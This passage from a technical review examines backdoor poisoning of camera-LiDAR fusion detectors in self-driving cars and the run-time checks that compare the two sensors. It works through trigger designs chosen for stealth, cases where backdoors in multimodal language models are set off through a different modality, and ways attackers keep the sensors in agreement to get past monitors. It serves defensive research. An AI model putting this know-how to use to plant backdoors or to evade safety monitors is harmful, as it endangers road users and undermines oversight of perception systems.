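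The attributions alone can't distinguish a backdoor that either sensor's trigger can activate from one that needs both triggers. If the backdoor works perfectly, each sensor gets 0.5 in both cases, even though a single clean sensor stops only the backdoor that needs both triggers. The interaction is −1 when either trigger is enough and +1 when both are needed, so it distinguishes the two. It is safest to publish all four rates, because anyone can compute the attributions and the interaction from them.

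The row without a trigger also supplies the baseline that is missing from *MOBA*, and the attributions subtract it.

The test also needs far more cars than the 49 on which *MOBA*'s percentages seem to be based. With 49 independent samples per row, the interaction in the example would have a standard error of about 0.07, too large to distinguish −0.01 from zero or a modest positive value. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take roughly 2,300 samples per row, though fewer might be enough if the same cars appear in all four rows. KITTI's validation frames contain enough cars for a digital test. A physical test is harder because both sensors record the same object, so the researcher would have to erase it from one sensor's data.

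As of December 2026, no published study of a fused 3D detector seems to report all four rates. A LiDAR trigger and an image trigger that each work on MVX-Net already exist, so much of the preparation is done. The remaining step is to train a network on both triggers together and test it with each one alone.

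## Triggers placed in both sensors

An attacker who expects a vehicle to compare or combine its sensors can try to plant a trigger in both. Zhang and colleagues suggested this in 2022 as an extension of their LiDAR attack. One part of their "combined" trigger would change the point cloud and another would change the camera image. They didn't test it, and there is still very little evidence on such triggers from driving systems.

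A trigger placed in both sensors removes the first premise of the argument that fusion protects against backdoors, which is that one sensor's data stay clean. The attack is not necessarily stronger, because its success depends on whether the network learns to respond to each part of the trigger alone or only to both together, and on how reliably each sensor registers its part.

### What each design offers an attacker

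An either-trigger backdoor activates when any one part of the trigger is present, while a both-trigger backdoor requires all parts. The either-trigger design is more reliable because it can still work when glare spoils the camera part or a distant car returns too few laser points. The both-trigger design is harder to set off by accident, which matters to attackers because an unexplained failure during testing could lead the developer to the poisoned data.

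Some invented figures show the size of the trade-off. Suppose the LiDAR registers its part of the trigger 95% of the time and the camera registers its part 80% of the time, independently. Suppose also that 1 vehicle in 1,000 happens to carry something that resembles the trigger in LiDAR data, and 1 in 200 carries something that resembles it in camera images.

| | Either-trigger | Both-trigger |
|---|---|---|
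| Opens when the attacker shows both parts | 99% | 76% |
| Possible range without independence | 95–100% | 75–80% |
| Ordinary vehicles that open it by accident | 1 in 167 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Possible range without independence | 1 in 200 to 1 in 167 | none to 1 in 1,000 |

In a test on 10,000 ordinary vehicles, the either-trigger backdoor would misfire about 60 times, while the both-trigger backdoor would have about a 5% chance of misfiring at least once.

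Assuming independence has little effect on the backdoor's estimated reliability but a large effect on how often it is expected to activate by accident. A single object, such as a roof box with a printed logo, can appear in both the point cloud and the image. If a tenth of the vehicles with a LiDAR look-alike also had a camera look-alike, the both-trigger backdoor would misfire on 1 vehicle in 10,000, 20 times the table's figure.

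Requiring triggers in both sensors has a drawback for the attacker too, because the backdoor fails if either trigger is missing. A dirty lens, or a filter that removes the pattern from the image, would prevent activation even if the LiDAR trigger worked perfectly.

Whichever design the attacker uses, altering both sensors' data may also make them agree on the false result, so that comparing them does not reveal the attack.

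### In late fusion, the combining rule decides

With late fusion, the attacker doesn't fully control which kind of backdoor results. If the poisoned data contain both parts of the trigger, each sensor's detector can learn the part its sensor records, so the false labels are no longer just noise to either detector.

Suppose each detector misses the car whenever its part of the trigger registers. With the figures above, the car disappears 76% of the time if the system keeps every box that either detector reports, and 99% if it keeps only boxes that both report. Keeping every box turns two separate backdoors into one that needs both triggers. It also makes accidental disappearances much rarer, which helps safety but makes the poisoning harder to discover.

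### Why a network may learn only one part

When a single network merges the features, its training determines how it uses the two parts. The toy detector from earlier can be given a trigger term for each sensor:

$$s=-1+3\ell+2c-w_L t_L-w_C t_C$$

An ordinary car still scores 4, and the detector reports a car when *s* is above zero. Suppose every poisoned frame contains both parts at equal strength, so the two weights grow together. When each weight reaches 3, the two parts together lower the score to −2 and hide the car, but one part alone lowers it only to 1, so the backdoor needs both. The loss on the poisoned frames keeps falling as the weights grow, and once each weight passes 4, either part alone hides the car. Longer training on the same data can therefore turn a backdoor that needs both triggers into one that either trigger can activate.

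If one part of the trigger gives a stronger signal than the other, the imbalance described earlier for the two sensors' ordinary features applies here too. When its signal is three times as strong, that part contributes 7.2 of a combined effect of 8 and hides the car by itself, while the weaker part does almost nothing by itself.

Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, tested a two-part trigger in models that answer written questions about pictures. The trigger combined a small patch in the picture with a particular word in the question, and was meant to make the model give a fixed wrong answer. When they trained only on samples with both parts, the word alone activated the backdoor nearly every time and the patch alone almost never did.

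They then split the poisoned data, 1% of the training set, into three equal groups. One group had both parts and the false answer. The other two had only the patch or only the word, with the correct answer. These counterexamples were meant to teach the model that one part is not enough. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each trigger at test time, averaged over eight trained models:

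| Patch | Counterexamples | Both parts | Patch only | Word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colour | no | 100.00% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| Plain colour | yes | 78.47% | 0.05% | 22.69% |
| Optimised | no | 99.99% | 0.02% | 98.15% |
| Optimised | yes | 98.29% | 0.22% | 1.09% |

Without counterexamples, the patch contributes almost nothing, although the attack succeeds almost every time when both parts of the trigger are present. Assuming the attack never succeeds without a trigger, the optimised patch has an interaction score of 0.02 without counterexamples and 0.97 with them. A backdoor that needs both parts would score 1.

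Removing the counterexamples also tripled the number of poisoned samples with false answers, since every poisoned sample then had one. This could explain some of the plain patch's drop from 100% to 78%. It probably doesn't explain why the word stopped working alone, because the word alone worked more often with less poisoned data. When Walmer and colleagues cut the total share of poisoned data to 0.1%, still with counterexamples, the word alone succeeded 45.1% of the time in the plain-patch attack, up from 22.7%.

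The figure of over 98% also comes from the best of five optimised patches, tested on one small model. Optimised patches had an average attack success rate of 91.8% across ten kinds of question-answering model and four image networks.

The toy detector shows why counterexamples help but may not be enough. If the three groups are the same size and the two parts are equally strong, the loss is smallest when both weights are 8/3. A car with one part of the trigger then scores 4/3, which gives a confidence of 79%, and a car with both parts scores −4/3, which gives 21%. A network that only adds up evidence can't separate these cases any better unless its other weights change too. A real network can learn a feature that responds only to the pair, but only if it detects both parts reliably, and the plain patch was apparently too hard to detect reliably.

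Walmer and colleagues blame the image network, which they took from another source and kept frozen, so the rest of the model could not use anything that network failed to pass on. The MVX-Net detector that Chaturvedi and colleagues attacked in *BadFusion* is similar, because most of its image network was frozen and its lookup keeps only some of the trigger's pixels. In such a detector, the camera trigger may well be weaker than the LiDAR trigger, and poisoning both sensors could then produce little more than a LiDAR backdoor. This would resemble the backdoor modality collapse that Wang and colleagues found in image editing.

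Counterexamples also take up some of the frames an attacker can alter. At the usual poisoning rate of 15%, an equal three-way split would leave false labels in only 5% of all frames. At a 5% poisoning rate, *MOBA*'s LiDAR trigger succeeded only 65% of the time on MVX-Net. A backdoor that requires both triggers might therefore need more poisoned data than a single-modality one, although two-thirds of the altered frames would have correct labels and look less suspicious to an annotator.

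### How well the stealth argument holds up

Walmer and colleagues see stealth as the main advantage of requiring two triggers. They argue that placing the triggers in different modalities makes the likelihood of accidental discovery "exponentially smaller", but they don't report how often ordinary inputs set off each kind of backdoor. Their argument also assumes that look-alikes for the two triggers rarely occur together, as the calculation with look-alikes shows.

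Their other test of stealth showed no clear benefit from using both triggers. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish poisoned models from clean ones by the weights in the last layer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best classifiers scored 0.54 and 0.60 on the two kinds of both-trigger model, and 0.53 to 0.61 on models with a single trigger.

Later experiments suggest that the method works better on some tasks than others. *BackdoorVLM* repeated the Dual-Key attack on the newer LLaVA-1.5. The attack succeeded 98.4% of the time when it aimed to make the model describe every picture as one particular image, but only 36.4% when the model had to replace one concept with another. A simpler two-part trigger reached 98.7% and 77.5% on the same tasks. Training the model to require both parts may have made the attack less reliable on the harder task, though the two attacks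 also used different triggers.

Results on robot arms were even less stable. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, poisoned 20% of the demonstrations used to train a network that turns camera images, joint positions and a written instruction into arm movements. They designed one attack to work only when both the joint positions and the image contained a trigger, and included counterexamples with a trigger in only one of them. On a cube-sorting dataset, the full trigger succeeded 79% of the time and a partial one 0%. On a pick-and-place dataset, the rates were 43% and 46%.

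With 100 test frames per dataset, the difference between 43% and 46% is too small to be meaningful. The same method evidently produced a backdoor that needed more than a partial trigger on one dataset but not on the other. The 0% result doesn't establish that the full image trigger would fail alone, because the counterexamples without the joint trigger used a weakened version of the image trigger, and the partial test seems to have used it too.

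An attacker who needs a backdoor that requires both triggers would have to test each trigger separately on a trained model. Someone who only poisons public data can't run these tests on the victim's detector, so they have to test a substitute model and hope it learned the same behavior.

### The nearest test on a driving system

Only one published result for a fused 3D detector seems to involve triggers in both sensors, and it is a baseline in *MOBA*. For this baseline, Chaturvedi and colleagues adapted BadFusion, their earlier image attack, to compare it with their new LiDAR trigger. They write that they embedded a LiDAR trigger in the point cloud "alongside the corresponding camera images". The wording is ambiguous, but since BadFusion is an image attack, it most likely means that both inputs contained a trigger.

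In the physical test on MVX-Net, this version reached an ASR of 63.26%, compared with 95.91% for *MOBA*'s trigger in the LiDAR data alone. If the total was 49 samples, as the other percentages suggest, the attacks succeeded 31 and 47 times respectively, a gap too large to be chance. At first sight, adding an image trigger made the attack much less effective.

But the two attacks also differed in their LiDAR triggers. *MOBA*'s was based on a detailed model of how the physical trigger reflects laser light at different angles and distances. Chaturvedi and colleagues present BadFusion as an earlier method that lacks such modelling, but they don't specify how much of it the BadFusion version shared. The two weaker versions of *MOBA* mentioned earlier each lacked part of this modelling. On MVX-Net, the one without the modelling for angle reached 81.63%, and the one without the modelling for distance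 reached 79.59%. If the two losses simply add up, a LiDAR trigger with neither kind of modelling would reach about 65%, or 32 out of 49, which is one more success than the two-sensor version had. A cruder LiDAR trigger could therefore explain the whole gap, even if the image trigger made no difference.

The image part was also at a disadvantage. To make the comparison fair, Chaturvedi and colleagues gave every attack the same sticker-like trigger, so BadFusion lost the pattern they had fitted to the detector's lookup. They also tested it on photographs of a real sticker taken with a new camera, instead of the edited KITTI frames on which BadFusion had done well.

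An image trigger that works in training but not on the road could also weaken the LiDAR trigger. In the toy detector, training a LiDAR trigger alone until its weight reaches 8 lowers the detector's confidence in a triggered car to below 2%. If training instead divides that weight equally between two triggers, each has a weight of 4. If the camera then fails to detect the image trigger on the road, the LiDAR trigger lowers the car's score only to zero, which gives a confidence of 50%. The published numbers fit this explanation as well as they fit the explanation that the LiDAR trigger was cruder.

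As with *MOBA*'s disappearance attack, the lower ASR doesn't mean the detector performed well, since its mAP under the two-sensor attack was only 12.15%. A fair test would keep *MOBA*'s LiDAR trigger unchanged, add an image trigger that works by itself on MVX-Net, and measure the four success rates described earlier.

### Single objects that mislead several sensors

To be of much use on the road, a trigger for both sensors needs an object that can reliably affect the camera and the LiDAR. Two studies that did not poison training suggest that this requirement is not a serious obstacle.

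In their 2021 work, Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the LiDAR detector and the camera detector both missed the object, in which case no rule for combining their boxes could recover it. Besides running simulations, they printed an altered miniature traffic cone and recorded it with a real camera and a real LiDAR. At 20 positions on a model road, the two detectors together found an ordinary cone 19 times and the altered one twice.

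Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, also included radar. They drove a test vehicle towards a parked car, first without and then with two small adversarial objects nearby. Without the objects, the LiDAR, camera and radar detectors found the car in 97%, 99% and 100% of frames, respectively. With the objects, they found it in 4%, 7% and 0% of 351 frames, and all three missed it in 90% of those frames.

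Needing both sensors to miss the car lowers the attack's success rate only slightly when each part of the attack works well. If the LiDAR and camera misses were independent, both would occur in 0.96 × 0.93, or about 89%, of frames, which is close to the measured 90%. The requirement lowered the success rate more at close range, where the vehicle detected the car in 24% of frames at 5 to 10 metres but in none beyond 15 metres.

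Both studies assumed an attacker who knows the detectors and optimises the object against them. Cao and colleagues needed this optimisation, since random changes to the cone's shape of about the same size succeeded only 8% of the time. A backdoor trigger only has to be distinctive in both camera and LiDAR data, as many ordinary objects are, because the detector learns to link it to the wrong output from poisoned training data. The physical results therefore make a dual-modality trigger more plausible, but they can't show whether a fused detector would learn both the camera and LiDAR parts of the trigger.

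### Opening a backdoor through the other modality

Poisoning the training data of only one modality may also leave the other open to attack. Wang, Yang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Under the Skin* (2026) with language models that also accept images. They planted backdoors in 13 such models by poisoning only the text in their training data, then searched for altered images that would produce the same behaviour alongside harmless text. For most combinations of trigger and planted behaviour, the altered images made that behaviour more frequent, and in some cases they worked better than the original text trigger.

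This happens because these models convert words and image patches into vectors of the same format and process them as one sequence. If part of an image produces a vector close to that of the trigger word, the model may respond as it would to the word itself. Preliminary results suggest that a model that uses cross-attention to keep the two kinds of input more separate is more resistant to this effect.

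If the same thing happened in a fused detector, an attacker who had poisoned only the point clouds could later trigger the backdoor through the camera. Checking the training images wouldn't detect the poisoning, since they would be clean. However, the attacker would need the trained model's parameters to search for a suitable image, whereas *BadFusion* and *MOBA* assume no access to them. The search can also fail. In a test on eight of the poisoned language models, it found working images for five within 500 steps.

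The usual fused detectors also lack the property that makes this possible in language models. MVX-Net and BEVFusion both keep the two sensors' features separate when combining them, so later layers can treat them differently. An image feature that happens to match a LiDAR trigger's value would therefore not have the same effect. The risk seems greater for detectors that turn both sensors' data into one sequence and apply self-attention to all of it. No one seems to have tested either kind of detector for this.

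## Checking at run time whether camera and LiDAR agree

A vehicle with both a camera and LiDAR can use each sensor to check the other, however its main detector uses their data. A cross-modal consistency check runs alongside the detector while the vehicle drives and raises an alarm when the camera and LiDAR data disagree. If a trigger makes only one sensor's detector fail, the failure should show up as a disagreement. Several groups have built such checks, but they tested them on false laser points, delayed data and ordinary detection errors, not on backdoors.

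### How a check works

A run-time check collects evidence from each sensor separately, matches it by location, measures how much the two sensors disagree, and decides whether the disagreement is large enough to act on. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, built one for a Volkswagen ID.3. Separate camera and LiDAR detectors each produce a list of objects in a shared coordinate frame. The monitor pairs the objects and compares their class, distance and box size. If the differences exceed limits derived from a safety analysis, the monitor raises a flag and the vehicle makes an emergency stop.

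A check that compares boxes in the image can score disagreement by overlap. Let *B_C* be the camera detector's box and *P*(*B_L*) the LiDAR detector's 3D box projected into the image. The disagreement is then

$$d = 1-\frac{|B_C\cap P(B_L)|}{|B_C\cup P(B_L)|}$$

The value of *d* is 0 when the two boxes are identical, and 1 when they don't touch or only one detector reports the object. The check raises an alarm when *d* exceeds a threshold, for example 0.5.

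The monitor on the ID.3 compares only objects inside a zone around the vehicle. The zone grows with speed and follows the steering angle. LiDAR usually covers a longer range and a wider field than a camera, so comparing every object would produce frequent mismatches that don't matter for safety. In a parking-lot test, Aslam and colleagues put a box with a car poster on it in the vehicle's path. The camera detector reported a truck, the LiDAR detector reported no vehicle, and the ID.3 stopped once the box entered the zone. The steps evidently work together on a real vehicle, but one staged scene isn't enough to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

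### Why the check needs its own evidence

Poisoned training would also shape the comparison if it were placed inside the fused detector, although that would be convenient because features from both sensors are already available there. Yang and colleagues designed a module that estimates which input is inconsistent with the others and gives it less weight, and they trained it with correct labels. Suppose a similar module were trained on data that included frames with a LiDAR trigger and a false label. In those frames, the image shows a car but the label has none, so the network can lower its loss by treating the clean image as the faulty input. When the trigger appears on the road, the module would then give less weight to the camera instead of the LiDAR.

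A check that runs after the detector can also fail if it learns from the same poisoned annotations. *VaLID* (Vats, Nizam and Davis, 2024) trains a small network to accept or reject each box from a LiDAR detector. The network's inputs are the position, size and confidence of the LiDAR box and of the matching camera box, with zeros if there is no match. In training, a LiDAR box counts as correct if its overlap with the labelled box is at least 0.7. If a poisoned detector shrinks the boxes around cars that carry the trigger, and the labels for those cars are just as small, the shrunken boxes count as correct. The network could then learn to accept small, confident LiDAR boxes that no camera box supports. Vats and colleagues did not study attacks, so this is a prediction.

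Running a separate detector on each sensor avoids most of the problem, because false labels should be only noise to a detector whose own data contain no trigger. A vehicle with a fused detector already has both sensors, so it needs only the computing power for another network. This avoids the expense of adding sensors. *TRIM* (2026), a study of monitors for LiDAR detectors, argues that extra sensors are not always worth their cost if they serve only for monitoring.

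A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute for comparing the two sensors. Aslam and colleagues' system includes such a monitor, which compares camera images with the detector's training data. It raised an alarm at a pedestrian lying in the road, a posture missing from that data. After the team retrained the system on recordings of the scene, the alarm no longer went off. A backdoor trigger is in the training data from the start, often in hundreds of frames, so such a monitor could treat it as familiar.

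Evidence from fixed rules is safer because labels cannot influence it. The same system includes a fallback that groups nearby LiDAR points into clusters and classifies them by size and shape. If a poisoned detector misses a car, the LiDAR still records the usual points from it, so the fallback should find the car. However, the system switches to the fallback only when the monitor for unfamiliar scenes raises an alarm, and Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested the switch.

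Shared training doesn't always hide a backdoor, though. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) describes a check that compares two stages of a single image detector, one that proposes regions that may contain an object and one that classifies those regions. Across four detectors, each trained from five random starting points in clean and backdoored versions, the two stages disagreed more in the backdoored versions. That makes sense if the attack changes only the final classification and the earlier stage still proposes the right region. A backdoored fused detector might show similar disagreement, but a defender can't count on it, because training could equally well suppress the proposal.

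### What the published checks detect

The best detection rates come from a check in *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which compares two measurements of depth rather than comparing objects. For the first, a neural network finds each point's disparity, which is how far it shifts between the images of two cameras. For the second, LiDAR points are projected into one of those images and converted to disparities. A pixel counts as inconsistent if the two values differ by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5%. The score is the share of inconsistent pixels among those that have a LiDAR point.

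Zhang and colleagues set the threshold by choosing how many normal recordings should score above it. They then tested the check on 1,000 KITTI recordings in which they had simulated a false cluster of LiDAR points, a bright spot of light on a camera image, or a combination of these. The check detected 99.46% of the attacks on average when the threshold was above every normal score, and 99.91% when 5% of normal recordings scored above it.

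Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested a check against attackers who manipulate the timing of sensor data. They trained a shared representation in which camera and LiDAR features can be compared directly. The check compares each of the last three images with each of the last three point clouds, which gives nine similarity scores. A classifier trained only on normal driving then flags unusual patterns in those scores.

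The check's AUC is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attacked sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. When the attack shifted timestamps by a constant amount, the AUC was 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes. When it shifted them at random, the AUC fell to 0.92 on KITTI and 0.88 on nuScenes, because some of the data still lined up.

| Check | What it compares | What the test involved | Detected | False alarms |
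|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Depth from LiDAR and from two cameras | False LiDAR points, bright spots in images | 99.46–99.91% | Set in advance at 0–5% of normal recordings |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Learned camera and LiDAR features | Manipulated timing | AUC 0.88–0.99 | Not stated as a single rate |
| Aslam and colleagues | Lists of detected objects | A poster of a car | One staged scene | Not measured |
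| Vats and colleagues | Camera and LiDAR boxes | Ordinary false LiDAR boxes | 63.9% removed | Up to 4% of correct boxes lost |

None of these tests included a poisoned detector. *Towards Robust Object Detection* tests its check against backdoors, but the check uses only one sensor. Khan and colleagues list a lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors as a research gap. The defences in the table show that this claim is too broad, but it is accurate for backdoors.

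The high detection rates for comparing raw depth probably don't carry over to backdoors. A sticker on a car is at the same distance in the camera and LiDAR data, so the data agree and only the detector's output is wrong. Even a digital trigger is too small to change the score much. In *BadFusion*, about 30 of the roughly 20,000 LiDAR points in the camera's view typically landed on the image trigger. If all 30 gave an inconsistent depth, the score would rise by only 0.15 percentage points. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the gap was much larger, with most normal scores below 20% and most attacked ones above 25%.

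To detect a backdoor, a check has to compare the detector's boxes with other evidence of the objects. Zhang and colleagues tried this as a baseline, using separate LiDAR and image detectors, and detected only 60% to 65% of the attacks. They explain that false points and bright spots often don't cover the important objects, so the boxes don't change. A successful backdoor always changes a box, so comparing boxes might detect backdoors better than comparing depth, although no one seems to have tested this.

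### Disappearance and the rule for combining boxes

When a trigger makes a detector miss a car, the detector's own confidence scores are of little help because, as *TRIM* notes, a missed object may leave no candidate box. The evidence has to come from the other sensor, and its effect depends on how the system combines the boxes.

The nuScenes counts by Cao, Jaber and colleagues, from one LiDAR-only and one camera-only detector, give an idea of what each rule would do. If a trigger works every time and appears on a representative sample of cars, the system reports these shares of them:

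| Rule | No trigger | LiDAR detector misses every triggered car | Camera detector misses every triggered car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a box if either detector reports it | 77.0% | 57.4% | 71.7% |
| Keep a box only if both report it | 52.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Let LiDAR decide | 71.7% | 0% | 71.7% |

Only the first rule keeps any car detections when the LiDAR detector is poisoned. Requiring both detectors to agree lets an attacker choose which one to poison, and it misses many cars even without an attack.

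*You Can't See Me* (2022) found the same weakness in a fusion method from Autoware, an actual driving system. The method confirms an obstacle only if the LiDAR and camera detections overlap by at least 50%. The study simulated laser attacks that remove an object's points from the LiDAR data, using 200 KITTI objects that detectors normally find with high confidence. As the attacks grew stronger, Autoware's detection rate fell from 44% to 0% for vehicles and from 63% to 0% for pedestrians, though the attacks did not alter the camera images.

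This attack involved no poisoning, but its result applies to backdoors better than most results from attacks without poisoning do. Autoware's rule uses only the boxes, so it treats a missing LiDAR box the same way whether the points disappeared or a backdoor suppressed the box. The cause does matter for the other two fused detectors in the study, Frustum-ConvNet and AVOD, which fell from 72% to 6% and from 82% to 8% for vehicles. They use the LiDAR points directly, and a backdoor leaves those points in place.

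Keeping every box also keeps the false ones. In Vats and colleagues' test on KITTI's hard category, the LiDAR detector PV-RCNN produced 5,364 correct boxes and 3,620 false ones. VaLID, which checks these boxes against a general-purpose camera detector, removed 73% of the false boxes and only 1.6% of the correct ones. This large gain in normal traffic explains why designers like this kind of verification. But VaLID can only reject the LiDAR detector's boxes, not add new ones, so it can't recover a car that a poisoned LiDAR detector misses, even when the camera records the car clearly.

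A system could use different rules for keeping a box and for trusting it. It could keep the box for a car that only the camera detector finds, slow down, and wait for more evidence before braking hard. To do this, it needs the car's distance, which a camera measures poorly. It can get the distance from the car's LiDAR points, which a disappearance backdoor leaves in place. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a model vehicle whose monitor used LiDAR points to find the distance of detected objects.

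### Resizing and the size of the mismatch

A resizing attack leaves both detectors with a box, so the check has to detect a mismatch between the boxes. If the attack shrinks each dimension of a LiDAR box to a quarter, the box's projection into the image covers about 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16, of the object. A correct camera box contains that projection, so their overlap is about 0.06 and the disagreement *d* is 0.94, which would exceed almost any threshold.

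Smaller changes are harder to catch. If the box shrinks to a fraction *s* of its size in every dimension around the same centre, its 3D overlap with the true box is *s*³, but the overlap of the projections is about *s*²:

| Each dimension shrinks to | 3D overlap with the true box | Overlap in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 63% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
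| 25% | 0.02 | 0.06 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5 overlap, the check would miss any attack that leaves the box with more than about 71% of its length, width and height. The box around a 4.5-metre car could shrink to 3.2 metres long without triggering an alarm. The 63% row covers the possibility that the 75% reduction in *BadFusion* refers to volume. The check would still catch that attack, but the overlap would be closer to the threshold.

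Raising the threshold to 0.7 would catch anything below about 84%, but it would also cause more false alarms because camera boxes are imprecise. Vats and colleagues matched boxes at 0.5 instead of KITTI's usual 0.7 to avoid discarding correct detections over small misalignments. Partly hidden cars can also cause false alarms, because a camera detector may outline only the visible part of a car while the LiDAR detector estimates the whole. Since this makes the camera box the smaller one, a check could treat a LiDAR box that is much smaller than the camera box as more suspicious than the reverse.

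The system's response to a failed match can make the attack more harmful. If the system keeps only boxes that both detectors report, an overlap of 0.06 leaves both boxes unmatched, so it drops the car and a resizing attack becomes a disappearance attack. VaLID might also drop the car, because its network would receive the shrunken box with zeros in place of the camera box, which normally suggests a false detection. If the system keeps every box, it reports a small object and a large one in the same direction, which is inconsistent but safer.

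All of this assumes that the camera detector is clean. Against an image trigger like the one in Chaturvedi and colleagues' *BadFusion*, a defender would need to check the fused detector's boxes against a LiDAR-only detector instead. Since the defender doesn't know in advance which sensor an attacker will choose, the vehicle would need both a camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector, and an alarm when either contradicts the fused output.

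### How many false alarms to expect

A low error rate per object can still produce constant alarms. Suppose a system compares 10 objects in each of 10 frames a second, and clean detectors disagree about 2% of them. That gives

$$10\times 10\times 0.02 = 2$$

false alarms a second, or 7,200 an hour. To bring this down to one an hour, the disagreement rate would have to be about 0.0003%.

The assumed 2% is also generous. In the nuScenes counts, about a third of the detected cars had a box from only one detector. The relevant pattern for a LiDAR disappearance attack is a car that only the camera detector reports, and 7% of the detected cars fit that pattern.

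The usual remedy is to wait until the disagreement persists. This helps less than it would if errors in successive frames were independent, because a car behind a hedge is still behind it a tenth of a second later. With independent errors, five disagreements in a row about the same object would have a probability of 0.02⁵, and false alarms would occur about once every 870 hours.

Suppose that 2% of comparisons still disagree, but each disagreement has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. New disagreements begin at a rate of 100 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2 a second, and 0.9⁴ (about 66%) of them last at least five frames. The system would raise a false alarm about every 8 seconds. Waiting for five frames removes most isolated errors, but it reduces false alarms far less than it would if errors were independent between frames. The wait also takes up to half a second, during which a vehicle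 at 108 km/h travels 15 metres.

Checks that give one score for the whole scene have an easier task, because they make 10 comparisons a second instead of 100. A false-alarm rate of 1% would still mean one false alarm every 10 seconds. Zhang and colleagues' strictest setting had no false alarms among the normal recordings used to set the threshold. If there were 1,000 such recordings, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or one false alarm every 33 seconds.

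Alarms therefore have to be rare or trigger only a mild response. An emergency stop at each disagreement, as in the ID.3 test, would be unusable at these rates and could cause rear-end collisions. Comparing only objects in the vehicle's path reduces false alarms in proportion to the number of objects excluded. With one relevant object instead of ten, a persistent false alarm would occur about every 76 seconds under the same assumptions.

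Alarms can also be useful without affecting the driving. Aslam and colleagues' system records the sensor data and the conflicting outputs whenever it raises an alarm. A backdoor should leave a distinctive pattern in these recordings, since the same kind of object would repeatedly cause the same mistake. Sorting the recordings by what the disagreements have in common could reveal a trigger after a few encounters.

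### When one sensor has little to contribute

A disagreement is informative only if both sensors could have detected the object. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of attacks that mislead LiDAR with mirrors, gives the example of low light, where a camera will naturally miss an obstacle that the LiDAR detects clearly. A simple check would discard that obstacle as a phantom, causing the disappearance that a backdoor attacker wants.

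Distance similarly affects how strongly a camera's failure to detect an object suggests that the object is fake. Suppose a camera detector almost never reports an object where there is none, and otherwise performs as in the nuScenes counts. If it fails to find a reported object within 10 metres, the odds that the object is real fall by a factor of about six, but beyond 50 metres they fall by a factor of only two. A check that treats both failures alike will raise too many alarms at long range or miss too many attacks at short range.

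Occlusion can also make one sensor's view worse than the other's, particularly if the camera and LiDAR are mounted at different heights. The check would have to estimate, for each object, whether each sensor had a fair chance of detecting it. The monitor on the model vehicle has separate statuses for agreement, disagreement and missing data. The missing-data status covers a failed sensor but not a dark image, which still arrives as data. *Seeing is Deceiving* calls it an unsolved problem to build a model that accounts for these conditions without too many false alarms.

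LiDAR is more accurate than the camera on average, and Vats and colleagues made it the primary detector for that reason. But if the check always accepts the LiDAR result when the two sensors disagree, it suppresses the alarm that a LiDAR trigger should set off. Relaxing the check in the dark also weakens the defence, because an attacker can choose to show the trigger at night. If the LiDAR detector then misses the car and the camera can't record it, no rule for combining boxes will recover it.

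A fused detector's reliance on LiDAR also limits which comparisons are useful. When Shahriar and colleagues delayed BEVFusion's LiDAR data by one frame, its mAP for cars fell by 65.5%, compared with 7.4% when they delayed the camera images by the same amount. The fused output evidently follows the LiDAR closely, so comparing it with the output of a LiDAR-only detector trained on the same poisoned point clouds would probably show both making the same mistake.

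The same experiment shows that agreement between sensors doesn't guarantee a correct result. When both inputs were delayed by one frame, the image and point cloud still matched, but mAP fell by 89.2% because the objects had moved.

More sensors would help. *Seeing is Deceiving* uses a test vehicle fitted with a thermal camera, which also works in the dark. Where the LiDAR reports a phantom object, the thermal camera records only the background temperature. Zhang and colleagues used one LiDAR and three cameras to find out which sensor was at fault. They compared depth measurements from different combinations of sensors and looked for the sensor that all the inconsistent combinations shared. They identified the attacked sensor 98% of the time with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. The method requires at least three unattacked sensors and, like their basic check, responds to false sensor data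 but not to a detector's errors on correct data.

### Attacks that keep the sensors in agreement

An attacker who knows about a consistency check can try to satisfy it. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, studied this with false LiDAR points and no poisoning. They first confirmed that fusion resists false points that don't correspond to anything in the image. Such attacks generally succeeded less than 5% of the time on three of the fused detectors. They succeeded more often on EPNet, which the paper attributes to that detector's tendency to report false objects even without an attack.

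Their "frustum attack" exploits the camera's inability to measure distance. The region of space that projects into a box in the image is a pyramid with its top cut off, called a frustum. False points inside the frustum of a real car are consistent with the image, even if they are many metres from the car. The attack worked to some degree on all eight systems they tested, which cover three LiDAR-only architectures and three kinds of fusion.

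For nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away, the attacker had at least one way to create a false object. At 35 metres, the attack could also hide about half of the cars from every detector except EPNet. These figures are upper limits, because a car counts as vulnerable if any tested combination of number of points and distance succeeded. In case studies, the false objects persisted through tracking over several frames, so waiting for repeated detections would not have stopped them. They also made the driving system Apollo brake in a simulator.

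Hallyburton and colleagues also tested three defences against false LiDAR points, and between 58% and 100% of the successful attacks passed them, depending on the defence and the detector. They did not test LIFE, the defence closest to a cross-modal check, which compares camera and LiDAR detections in the image. They argue from its design that it would miss the attack, and they cite its creators' statement that it can't detect false points behind or very near existing objects. The project's web page, Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists LIFE separately from the defences that the team tested.

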